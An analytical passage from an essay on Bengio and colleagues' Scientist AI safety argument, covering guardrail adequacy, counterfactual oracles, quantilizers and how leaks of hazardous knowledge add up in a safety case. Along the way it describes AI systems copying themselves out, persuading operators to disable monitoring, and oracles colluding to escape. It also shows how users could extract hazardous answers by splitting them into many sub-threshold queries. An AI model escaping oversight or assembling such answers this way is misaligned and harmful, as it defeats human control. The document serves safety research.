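The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer the number only to give a sense of scale. Bengio makes the same point with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, a player who moves at random for 100 turns has a 10^−200 chance of choosing well every time.

The paper's other examples of harmful events would also each require a long series of misjudged answers. The system might reduce people's ability to inspect it or shut it down, perhaps by copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to disable monitoring. Or it might help a single actor, possibly a third party, accumulate money, computing power or political influence.

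To test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones within a narrow band. They would reject the claim if they found many. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding none would not prove the claim, and that a proof would require structural arguments or carefully calibrated sampling from the bands.

### A truth that needs no errors

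A Predictor doesn't have to make any errors to report a hazardous truth, and (1/100)^0 = 1. Any Predictor that has learned enough will give the true hypothesis a high probability, and a perfect one will do so most reliably.

The guardrail then decides whether a reader sees the answer, using the Predictor's own estimate of the harm from releasing it. Suppose first that an honest estimate would be above the guardrail's limit. The guardrail withholds the answer if the Predictor gives that estimate, but a single estimate that falls below the limit lets the answer out. In the chatbot example, one Predictor in 100 would make a given error, so a harm that needs only one error is far more likely than a harm that needs 10,000.

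The size of the error also matters. Missing a glaring hazard would take a very large error, which the rarity argument covers. But a small error could let through a hypothesis whose honest harm estimate is only just above the limit. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

Suppose the honest estimate is below the limit, but the answer still enables a catastrophe. The guardrail releases the answer, and the Predictor has made no error. It doesn't matter how rare dishonest Predictors are, because a perfect Predictor would lead to the same outcome.

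The theorem holds for any harmful event the designers specify, including one that involves misuse, such as "someone uses an answer to start an epidemic". But the reason for expecting R_shell to be small, that the harm takes many errors or large ones, does not apply to misuse.

### Guardrail adequacy

The safety case therefore needs to assume something about the perfect Predictor too. Guardrail adequacy is the condition that a perfectly honest Predictor, deployed behind its guardrail, keeps harm below the safety threshold. In the notation of the 2026 paper,

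a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe

where P_n is the honest posterior, a_H(P_n) is the amount by which deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harmful event H, and A_safe is the threshold.

The theorem does not establish this condition. If the condition is false, the perfect Predictor is itself dangerous. Predictors very close to perfect would release almost the same answers, so nearly all the Predictors in the band with the lowest loss could be dangerous too. R_shell could then be close to 1, and an upper bound of 1 on a probability gives no information. More training would not help, because it moves the system towards the perfect Predictor.

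In an appendix to the paper, Bengio and colleagues give a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the trained Predictor approaches the honest posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as an honest one. This argument does not depend on C_bad being small, but it still depends on guardrail adequacy. They call accuracy and guardrail adequacy the "irreducible burden" of the safety argument.

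They also explain why a good guardrail may not satisfy the condition. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, while the safety threshold applies to everything the system releases. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of an epidemic by less than 0.01, or the odds by about 1%. If an attacker collects 1,000 answers just below this limit and their effects add up, the log-odds rise by almost 10. This multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which would raise a one-in-a-million probability of an epidemic to about 2%. A developer could prevent this by limiting the total increase for the whole deployment and dividing that limit among the answers, but the paper leaves the details to future work.

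A second problem would remain even if the condition held exactly. The guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm, which at best match the honest posterior, and the paper uses that posterior to define which Predictors are dangerous. Suppose the data lack relevant facts, so the posterior gives a one-in-a-million chance that releasing a certain hypothesis will lead to a catastrophe, when the true chance is one in ten. Even with a perfect Predictor, the guardrail would release the hypothesis, and the Predictor would still count as safe by definition. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to assess the relevant hazards correctly.

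This matters most for new hypotheses. The data on an old poison include records of poisonings, so a system can learn that information about the poison is dangerous. A mechanism that nobody has thought of has no such record, so the system has to infer the danger from how similar things have behaved. Averaging over theories helps somewhat, because the harm estimate will reflect even a minority of theories that imply an attack is possible. It helps much less with a danger that nothing in the data suggests.

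The condition also depends on abstention being the safe choice. That assumption is reasonable for a question about how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but less so for a question from a doctor trying to stop an outbreak. The paper says that settings where abstention has its own risks need a separate analysis.

Apart from these assumptions, Bengio and colleagues exclude several problems from their argument. The most relevant is deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor to do harm. They also exclude adversarial questions, which a user designs to get around the safeguards, and deployments in which several Predictors interact. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, also says that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that use the Predictor.

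### Asking as if nobody will read the answer

Scientist AI also uses a safeguard from earlier work on oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that wants to escape and has at least one possible answer that would persuade or trick people into releasing it. If the oracle cares about what happens after people read its answer, it will give that one.

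The counterfactual oracle is a proposed way to keep a question-answering AI from manipulating its readers. Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance that a machine hides the answer, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read the answer. Because the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if its answer stays hidden.

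Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a forecast, each company made a fixed profit. When people did see it, the forecast changed the result. For example, a company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 after people saw a forecast of 6. Training reduced the network's error to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, because the network had learned to predict what each company would make if nobody saw the forecast.

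Two later papers describe the design with diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle loses its incentive to manipulate because the actual world no longer affects its reward. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the diagram for cases where people read the answer has no arrow to the reward, but it still has an arrow from the answer to the world, and a hazardous hypothesis does its damage through that influence.

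The 2025 version of Scientist AI uses the same idea without having to hide real answers. A user can ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that the system's output will have no effect, for example because someone deletes it immediately. This is a sensible way to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, but it does not keep hazardous knowledge from a real reader. In the locked safe example, the combination is the same whether or not anyone reads the answer, so a system that assumes its answer will go unread still returns the right combination, and a burglar who reads it can open the safe.

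An estimate of harm that assumed nobody reads the system's answer would be dangerously misleading. Suppose that the chance of a burglary is 1% if nobody reads the combination and 30% if the system publishes it. An honest system asked for the chance of a burglary, assuming nobody reads its answer, would correctly give 1%. A guardrail that relied on this number would allow the system to publish the combination.

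Bengio and colleagues avoid this mistake. In 2025 they proposed that a second copy of the system should estimate what would happen if people saw the first copy's answer. In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares releasing an answer with abstaining, so its calculation includes the reader. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which describes another variant of the counterfactual oracle, points out that a forecast of a future risk should ideally become a self-negating prophecy, because people read it and prevent the harm. That benefit also depends on readers, so a system cannot tell helpful warnings from dangerous disclosures without considering who will read them and what those readers will do.

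Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers people have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no". This is closer to what hazardous knowledge requires, because it limits how much a reader can learn from each answer. But a user can easily get around the limit by asking several questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve a list of candidates, so ten answers are enough to pick out one candidate from 1,024. Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed a related danger, that two oracles could give answers that are safe separately but dangerous together. They were worried about oracles colluding to escape, but a user can also assemble hazardous knowledge from honest answers without any collusion.

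### Misalignment and misuse as separate problems

Bengio and colleagues could fairly reply that they never claimed to solve misuse. Misalignment is a serious problem, and a proof about it can be sound without covering misuse. In their 2025 paper, they say that preventing misuse will take further measures, including guardrails, security around the system, and laws. On this view, a hazardous hypothesis is a reason to add safeguards to Scientist AI, not to prefer an agent, which could reveal the same hypothesis and might also act on it.

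Their stronger reply is that any automated defence against misuse needs an honest judge of whether an answer would help an attacker. An AI judge with hidden goals could approve dangerous answers whenever that suited its purposes, and people might not notice. The 2026 paper suggests that misalignment may already help malicious users get dangerous knowledge out of today's AI systems despite their safety training. An honest Predictor would at least report the harm it expects. Bengio argues that such a system might fail to reveal something it knows, but that with enough data and computing power its confident statements would be trustworthy. When it was unsure whether an action was harmful, people could err on the side of caution.

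This is a good argument that honesty is necessary, at least where the judge is an AI system, but it doesn't show that honesty is enough. Dishonesty isn't needed to explain why the biosecurity board reversed its advice on the H5N1 papers, and an honest Predictor could misjudge a new hypothesis just as easily.

The two problems are also less separate than they look, because accuracy affects both. LawZero describes accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. That is plausible for misalignment, since a more accurate Predictor has less room for coordinated deception. For hazardous knowledge, greater accuracy lets the system find more dangerous truths, but it also improves the guardrail's estimates of which truths are dangerous. Nobody has shown that the improvement in the guardrail will outweigh the increase in dangerous findings. If one system finds 100 hazardous hypotheses and its guardrail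 misses 10% of them, it releases 10. A more capable successor might find 10,000 and miss only 1%, in which case it would release 100 despite having a guardrail ten times as reliable.

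## Whether a prior over theories can serve as a safe base distribution

A guardrail acts only after the system has found an answer, but the way the system picks its answers might also offer some protection. A theory sampler draws theories at random instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. A certain kind of random choice provably limits the harm an AI agent can do. If the same limit applied to theories, a theory sampler would rarely return a hazardous hypothesis, even without a guardrail.

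### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. To illustrate the problem quantilizers address, MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes an AI system whose task is to make money on the stock market. If the system simply maximises expected profit, it may choose a strategy that crashes the market, because its goal does not mention crashes.

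A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that people have reason to think is mostly harmless. In the stock market example, this could be the strategies human traders use, weighted by how often they use them. The quantilizer ranks the strategies by expected profit and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q, so with q = 0.01 it picks from the top 1%. With q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

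Write γ(a) for the probability of option a under the base distribution and p(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The options in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to one. All other options get a probability of zero. For every option, therefore,

p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Now let c(a) be the harm that option a would do, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives

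Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The left side is the expected harm from the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution.

Suppose that one in a million human trading strategies would crash the market. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause a crash with a probability of at most one in 10,000. It would reach that figure only if every strategy that crashes the market were among the most profitable 1%. A maximiser would certainly cause a crash if the most profitable strategy was one that crashes the market.

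The bound holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely safe. The limit has to apply to every option because all the hidden harm might lie in the option the system favours most. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and explains Taylor's proof that no other method with the same limit can achieve a higher expected score.

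The guarantee is only useful if the base distribution does little harm, and *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate that harm. There is at least a long record of human actions, and very few of the enormous number people have taken led to a catastrophe. People also rarely try bizarre strategies, such as MIRI's example of reducing cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common, so a base of human actions gives these strategies very little probability. People may forget to mention some dangers when they specify a goal, but *When to use quantilization* argues that they should at least remember the mistakes they often make themselves.

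### Replacing actions with theories

The obvious base distribution for a theory sampler is its prior. Bayes' rule then shows how far the posterior moves away from it:

posterior(T) = prior(T) × P(D|T)/P(D)

Here P(D|T) is the likelihood of the data D under theory T, and P(D) is the average of this likelihood over all theories, weighted by their priors. Observing D multiplies a theory's probability by P(D|T)/P(D). In the coin example, P(D) for four heads was 1/18 + 2/18 = 1/6, and the likelihood under the two-headed theory was 1, so that theory's probability grew by a factor of 6, from 1/9 to 2/3.

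For discrete data, such as coin tosses, a likelihood can never exceed 1, so the factor can never exceed 1/P(D). The same steps as before give

expected harm under the posterior ≤ (1/P(D)) × expected harm under the prior

This has the form of Taylor's bound, with P(D) in place of q. But a designer chooses q in advance, whereas P(D) shrinks as data accumulate, because a long series of observations is less probable than a short one. Any particular sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million. If the hazardous theories have a total prior probability of one in a million, 20 tosses raise the upper bound on their posterior probability to about 100%, which rules nothing out. A Scientist AI would train on far more data. With continuous measurements, the likelihood is a density that can exceed 1, so even this bound need not hold.

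An empty bound doesn't mean that hazardous theories have actually become more probable, since coin tosses reveal nothing about viruses. That depends on the Bayes factor, the number of times more probable the data are under the hazardous theories than under the others. Suppose the hazardous theories start with a total probability of one in a million, and the data favour them by a Bayes factor of 100,000. Their odds become

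1/1,000,000 × 100,000 = 1/10

At odds of 1 to 10, about one draw in eleven (9%) would now return a hazardous theory. Just five independent findings, each ten times more probable under the hazardous theories than under the others, would be enough to raise the probability this far. A sixth would raise it to 50%, and a seventh to 91%. With a quantilizer, the probability could rise to 9% only if the designer had set it to sample from the best 0.001% of its base distribution.

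The theorem about dangerous Predictors in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues also has the form of Taylor's bound, with C_bad in place of 1/q, but its base distribution is the range of Predictors that exist before training. The paper distinguishes this from the prior over theories. Bengio and colleagues can argue that C_bad is small because nothing in training favours dangerous Predictors. That argument doesn't work for dangerous theories, because the evidence favours a dangerous theory when it is true.

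### Why the prior is harmless at first

Suppose a safe's combination has three numbers, each from 0 to 99, which makes a million possible combinations. A system with no evidence gives them all the same probability, so a burglar who tries one of its guesses has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe. Then the system analyses a blurry video of the owner turning the dial, which rules out all but eleven combinations. The burglar's chance is now one in eleven, or about 9%.

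The system's first guesses were harmless only because it had no information about the safe. A prior over theories is harmless for the same reason, so it loses that protection as the system learns. A base distribution of human actions stays mostly harmless even when the people in it are well informed. Human traders, for example, know a lot about markets and still rarely crash them.

A prior over theories does not favour safe theories over dangerous ones. A simplicity prior ranks theories by length, and evidence tends to favour the true ones, but neither length nor truth measures harm. For example, the right combination to a lock is exactly as long as the wrong ones, so length does not distinguish the one that opens it. A long theory may also describe something harmless, such as the migration of geese.

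Bengio and colleagues intend the prior to be neutral about everything except how the world works, and they want evidence to reweight theories without regard to the consequences. They require every causal model to have a prior probability above zero, so that evidence can raise the probability of any of them. A quantilizer never picks an option that its base distribution rules out, but this prior offers no such protection because it rules out no causal model. A developer could deliberately lower the prior probability of hazardous theories, but that would make the prior less neutral.

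### Limiting how far the posterior can move

A cap on how far a theory's probability can rise above its prior would restore Taylor's guarantee. If the designers set the cap at 1,000 times the prior, hazardous theories that start at a probability of one in a million could never exceed 0.1%, however strong the evidence for them.

The cap would apply to every other theory too, and most useful theories start with probabilities far below one in a million. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so a theory that takes 40 bits to state, the length of five characters of plain text, starts at about one in a trillion. A cap of 1,000 would keep it at or below one in a billion, even if every experiment confirmed it. It could reach 50% only if the cap were about 500 billion, which would also let the hazardous theories rise from one in a million to near certainty. With a simplicity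 prior as the base, any cap high enough to let most useful theories become probable would therefore let the hazardous ones become probable too.

A milder option is to penalise the system for moving away from its base. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, analyses a system that seeks a high average score but pays a penalty for diverging from a base distribution. One common measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each option has become and averages this over the system's own draws. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best distribution for the system to use is

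P(x) ∝ base(x) × e^(score(x)/λ)

Suppose the base is the prior, the score is the natural logarithm of the likelihood, and λ is 1. The exponential cancels the logarithm, so the result is the ordinary posterior, proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Bayes' rule therefore already includes a KL penalty, yet the hazardous theories still reached 9%.

The designers could strengthen the penalty. Doubling λ replaces each likelihood with its square root, so each piece of evidence counts half as much. The table compares the options for a group of theories that starts with a probability of one in a million, with the group treated as one theory and its rivals as another.

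| Findings that are ten times likelier if the theory is true | Ordinary posterior | Penalty doubled | Capped at 1,000 times the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 9% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 91% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 14 | almost 100% | 91% | 0.1% |

The stronger penalty only delays the rise in the theory's probability, which now takes ten findings instead of five. The delay might be valuable if defenders used the time to prepare. But the same delay would apply to a true theory about preventing a disease, so medical researchers would need twice as much evidence to reach the same conclusion. The probabilities would also no longer be calibrated, so a guardrail that used them to estimate harm would react too slowly to evidence of danger.

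A strict limit on the KL divergence would not work much better. The divergence is an average, so a rare theory can become far more probable without adding much to it. Raising the probability of a group of theories from one in a million to 9% can take as little as 1.4 bits. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also stop the system from becoming certain which of three equally plausible explanations is correct, because that takes about 1.6 bits.

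According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback includes a KL penalty, which keeps the chatbot close to an earlier version of itself. But according to the post on Rényi divergence, only a penalty on the largest increase in any option's probability gives a quantilizer. With a simplicity prior, that penalty has the same problems as the cap.

### Hypotheses that scientists already publish

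The designers could also replace the simplicity prior with a base drawn from the hypotheses that human scientists publish, which are the closest equivalent to ordinary human actions. Scientists have published millions of papers, and very few have helped anyone cause a catastrophe. Unlike wild guesses, these hypotheses come from people who know their fields, so their good record doesn't depend on a lack of information. Authors and editors also hold back some dangerous details, although the H5N1 dispute shows that they struggle to agree on which ones.

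In the strictest version, the system would weigh only hypotheses that are already in the literature. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested giving Scientist AI all existing scientific theories to evaluate, to keep its search from overlooking any, not to confine it to them. A system confined to published theories could not propose a new one, but it could still do valuable work by settling disputes between them. Its readers could find each hypothesis elsewhere.

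But they could not find the probabilities elsewhere. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidate mechanisms, the sampler raised the probability of one from 0.001 to 0.5, a factor of 500. A cap of 10 on that factor would limit the probability to 0.01, so an attacker who could afford only one trial would have a 1% chance of success instead of 50%. The cap would reduce the chance of success equally for a medical researcher with money for one trial.

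A looser version would train a model to write new hypotheses of the kind that scientists publish, then pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of them. This is a true quantilizer, so Taylor's bound applies as long as the model imitates scientists accurately. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers from models that imitate human writing, gives reasons to doubt this approach. A model that imitates an ordinary good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution. Selecting the best of many outputs makes the model both more capable and more dangerous.

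For example, suppose that one in 100,000 of the hypotheses scientists publish is a major discovery, and one in ten million is hazardous. With q = 0.001, up to one in 100 of the quantilizer's hypotheses would be a major discovery, and up to one in 10,000 would be hazardous. Both upper limits are 1,000 times the rates among published hypotheses. Whether the extra discoveries justify the extra risk depends on how much harm a hazardous hypothesis would do. Quantilizing also requires more computation, since finding an output in the top thousandth takes about 1,000 draws.

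The actual harm would also probably be close to the upper limit, because a quantilizer that picks hypotheses would score them by credibility, and a hypothesis usually has to be true to be dangerous. If one published hypothesis in ten is true and the quantilizer selects exactly that tenth, it also selects nearly all the dangerous ones, and the expected harm rises by almost the full factor of ten. By contrast, a quantilizer that picks trading strategies reaches its limit only if the harmful strategies happen to be the most profitable ones.

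The record of human publishing is also less reassuring for outputs that humans would rarely produce. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that strong selection could lead a model to imitate a biologist more capable than any living one, whose well-meant invention makes engineered pandemics easier. The model might even imitate a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. One reader replies in the comments that quantilizers were meant to be safer than maximisers when the base is safe and the task needs little selection, and were never meant to make such models safer.

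Scientific discovery often needs a lot of selection. The post on Rényi divergence gives the example of a person and an AI system that can both solve Sudoku puzzles, though the system cannot use the person's method. The system usually fails when it imitates the person, so a quantilizer with these imitations as its base distribution will usually fail too, unless q is very small. The same would happen with scientific problems that an AI system can solve only by methods no human uses, which are the problems people most need its help with.

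A quantilizer may also miss benefits that its score leaves out. An odd result with a low score sometimes turns out to matter more than anything else published that year. *When to use quantilization* notes that Taylor's guarantee covers hidden harms but not enormous hidden benefits, which selecting for high scores could make rarer.

### Whether most true theories are harmless

Bengio and colleagues argue that, under a broad prior, the mechanisms that could support a difficult harmful plan should take up only a small part of the space of possible models, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordinated structure. This is a plausible reason to expect hazardous theories to start with a low probability, but it doesn't limit how far the evidence can raise that probability. The theories in the 9% example started at one in a million.

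A prior limits, on average, how much the probability of a group of theories can rise. Before the data arrive, the group's expected posterior probability equals its prior probability, so according to the prior, a group that starts at one in a million has at most about a one-in-90,000 chance of reaching 9%. This limit applies to any group that someone could list in advance. But nobody can list the dangerous truths in advance, because which hypotheses are dangerous depends on which are true. If a safe has a million possible combinations, for example, any of them would open it if it were the right one, and one is certain to be right, so the system will find it with enough evidence.

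A better reply is that with enough evidence, the posterior concentrates on the truth, and most truths about stars, geese or grammar are of no use to an attacker. This is a good reason to think that a theory sampler would rarely return anything hazardous if people asked it questions at random.

People choose what to ask, so someone looking for dangerous information can find it even if only a tiny share of all true answers is dangerous. Among the true answers to questions about how a certain pathogen spreads, for example, the dangerous share could be large. Even a tiny share can matter if the harm is severe enough or the system answers enough questions.

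The reply is more useful as an argument about how much scientists would lose if the system were made safe. If only a few truths are dangerous, a system could withhold all of them and still give scientists nearly everything they want. But it would need a way to recognise the dangerous truths, and neither the prior nor the evidence for a theory provides one.

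## How to count hazardous knowledge in a safety argument

Any method of recognising dangerous truths will sometimes fail. A safety case therefore needs to include an estimate of the harm from these failures, first for a single answer and then in total for everything the system releases.

### The harm from one answer

An answer adds only the harm that would not have happened without it. The harm from releasing it is therefore

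harm of release = [P(catastrophe, given release) − P(catastrophe, given abstention)] × severity

The output guardrail in the 2026 Scientist AI design makes a similar comparison in log-odds.

Suppose an answer about a disease could help someone start an epidemic that would kill a million people. A first estimate might put the chance of such an epidemic over the next ten years at 0.5% if the system releases the answer and at zero if it abstains. Multiplying the difference by a million gives 5,000 expected deaths. Three corrections lower this estimate.

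| What the estimate includes | Chance of epidemic with release | Chance with abstention | Expected deaths from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attackers who read the answer | 0.5% | 0% | 5,000 |
| Attackers may learn the same thing elsewhere | 0.5% | 0.2% | 3,000 |
| Defenders read the answer too | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1,000 |
| The answer also leads to a treatment that saves 400 people | 0.3% | 0.2% | 600 |

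Rediscovery by others raises the chance of an epidemic if the developer withholds the hypothesis, and better defences lower it if the developer releases the hypothesis. The treatment is for a different illness and affects neither probability, so the 400 lives it saves are subtracted at the end. If the 0.3% already accounts for defenders, subtracting their contribution again would count it twice.

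### What attackers would learn anyway

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a framework for judging whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. The first question is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Publication helps attackers most when they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use a finding but not capable enough to make it themselves.

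The size of this correction depends on who the attackers are. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that sharing an easily discovered hazard does little damage if the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, because they probably know it already. Sharing it does more damage if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never discover it themselves. A safety argument for a public chatbot has to account for unskilled attackers. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists "destructive chaos from weak actors" as a category of catastrophic risk separate from loss of control.

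The correction also depends on how long rediscovery would take. Suppose attackers who know a fact have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Releasing the fact now adds about 0.3 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe if they would have found it in three years anyway, and about 3 points if they would have needed thirty.

AI will probably shorten these delays. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement on weaknesses in cryptography cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is a good reason to look for weaknesses before an adversary does, but a weaker reason to publish them.

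Researchers sometimes add that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think people deciding whether to publish should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose five laboratories have the same hazardous result, and each correctly predicts that the other four will publish it. Each can then say that its own paper adds no harm, even though the five papers together cause all of the harm.

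The same thing can happen inside a single AI system. Bengio and colleagues measure the harm of one answer by changing the response to that query and keeping how the system responds to every other query the same. If the system would also answer a reworded version of the question, each answer may look harmless because withholding it alone would leave the other available. Their measure for the whole deployment avoids this problem because it compares the system with one that abstains from every question.

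A developer that ignores rival publications can end up with an estimate it knows is wrong. If a competitor's paper will come out tomorrow regardless, withholding the same information today has some downside and prevents almost nothing. A reasonable compromise would let a developer count a rival's publication once it has happened, but not use a predicted one as an excuse.

### What defenders gain

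Knowledge helps defenders only if it is new to them, they can find a fix, and the fix can spread. Knowledge of a software flaw usually meets these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. The researcher saw no simple and completely effective remedy short of replacing the systems, which is expensive for a large building. Some viruses are even harder to defend against, because nobody has managed to make a vaccine.

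Experts often disagree about whether disclosure has helped defenders. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a finding about mousepox, which raised fears that someone could make smallpox resistant to vaccination. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought publication was safer partly because another team might otherwise create something similar by accident. Critics saw only danger in the paper, but some experts thought it had helped by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough. The paper also prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues suggest that disclosure needed a stronger justification than usual because the worst outcome threatened civilisation.

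Warnings also reach attackers. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. A warning therefore has to help defenders more than it helps people looking for ideas.

Developers can improve the balance by controlling who learns what first. Nielsen (2024) describes differential technological development as the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and accelerate those that improve safety. The term comes from a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The working paper *Differential technology development* turns the idea into a principle about timing, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) apply that principle to synthetic biology and AI in *Risk-sensitive innovation*. Their model is climate policy, where governments have brought forward low-emission technologies to reduce the harm from older ones. Developers of a theory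 sampler could follow the same principle by releasing a hypothesis about detecting a disease to everyone, and one about how it spreads only to those preparing for an outbreak.

Defenders learned of the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 in roughly this order: the companies told the US government first, and *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency heard about them from its American partner through classified channels. Earlier that year, Anthropic had been much more open about other attacks its AI had helped to find. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two, neither of which affected any system in use.

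Giving defenders a head start can make disclosure better than silence. In the epidemic example, suppose that only vetted public health laboratories see the answer, and that their preparations reduce the chance of an epidemic to 0.1%, compared with 0.2% if the system abstains. Telling only the laboratories then prevents 1,000 expected deaths relative to abstaining, while telling everyone adds 1,000. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend comparing all the available ways of disclosing something. A system that can only answer everyone or no one could not choose the best option in this example, which is to tell only the laboratories.

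### What withholding costs

In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They kept its genetic sequence out of the public databases, and the journal accepted this because no treatment was known. The decision also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues conclude that excessive caution can make a risk harder to assess.

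A theory sampler's check could also withhold a harmless hypothesis by mistake. Nobody would then test the hypothesis, so there would be no evidence to correct the mistake. Some trusted people therefore need to see what the system withholds.

Withholding an answer also loses any good it would have done outside security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave these benefits, among which they name economic growth and scientific progress, out of their framework. A finding that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing if these benefits are large enough.

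### How uncertain the numbers are

Published estimates of such risks vary widely. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from a study that put the annual chance of an accidental pandemic from US research on dangerous pathogens at 0.002% to 0.1%. The paper doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four, assuming that a quarter of the world's research is American. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year, a fifty-fold range.

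Severity is uncertain too. In the same study, the estimated death toll from a laboratory outbreak of an existing flu virus ranges from 4 million to 80 million. Combining the low figures gives 640 expected deaths a year, and combining the high ones gives 640,000. Specialists had studied this kind of research closely, so an estimate for a hypothesis nobody has seen before is unlikely to be more precise.

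Lewis and colleagues treat such uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more damage than overestimating it. If an attack is equally likely to kill 1,000 people or a million, the expected number of deaths is about 500,000, nearly all of which comes from the higher estimate. Research that narrows the range is therefore very valuable, even when it produces no new defence.

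### From one answer to a million

Suppose that one query in 10,000 would yield a hazardous hypothesis, and that the check misses 1% of these. On average, one query in a million then leaks a hazardous hypothesis. If leaks are independent, the probability of at least one leak over a million queries is 63%.

A million queries yield about 100 hazardous hypotheses. The check stops 99% of them, so it misses one on average, and a leak is more likely than not. To reduce the probability of a leak to 1%, the check would have to miss only about one in 10,000 hazardous hypotheses, or about 0.01 on average per million queries.

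| Miss rate | 10,000 queries | 1 million queries | 100 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

The acceptable miss rate therefore depends on how many people use the system. It is also hard to show that a check achieves that rate. To be 95% confident that a check misses fewer than one hazardous hypothesis in 10,000, a developer would have to test it on about 30,000 hazardous hypotheses without a miss. Ordinary use would supply that many only after about 300 million queries. Assembling them deliberately would create a very dangerous collection, and it would consist mostly of known hazards, although the main worry is unknown ones.

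Most leaks would not cause a catastrophe, since the reader must also be willing and able to act. If one leaked hypothesis in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, a million queries with a 1% miss rate would add a risk of about 0.1%. Safeguards outside the AI system can lower this further. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) argued for checking all commercial orders of synthetic DNA against a confidential list of hazardous sequences. Such screening was voluntary at the time. A safety case that relies on outside safeguards has to show that they exist and be revisited if they weaken.

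### When misses are not independent

The 63% figure depends on every query having the same small, independent chance of a leak. Real misses would probably cluster. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the check has a blind spot covering all 100 hazardous hypotheses, and that otherwise it catches every one. The probability of any leak falls from 63% to 1%, but a leak would release all 100 hypotheses, so the average number of leaks is still one. A developer who reported only the probability of any leak would make this check look 63 times safer than one whose misses are independent.

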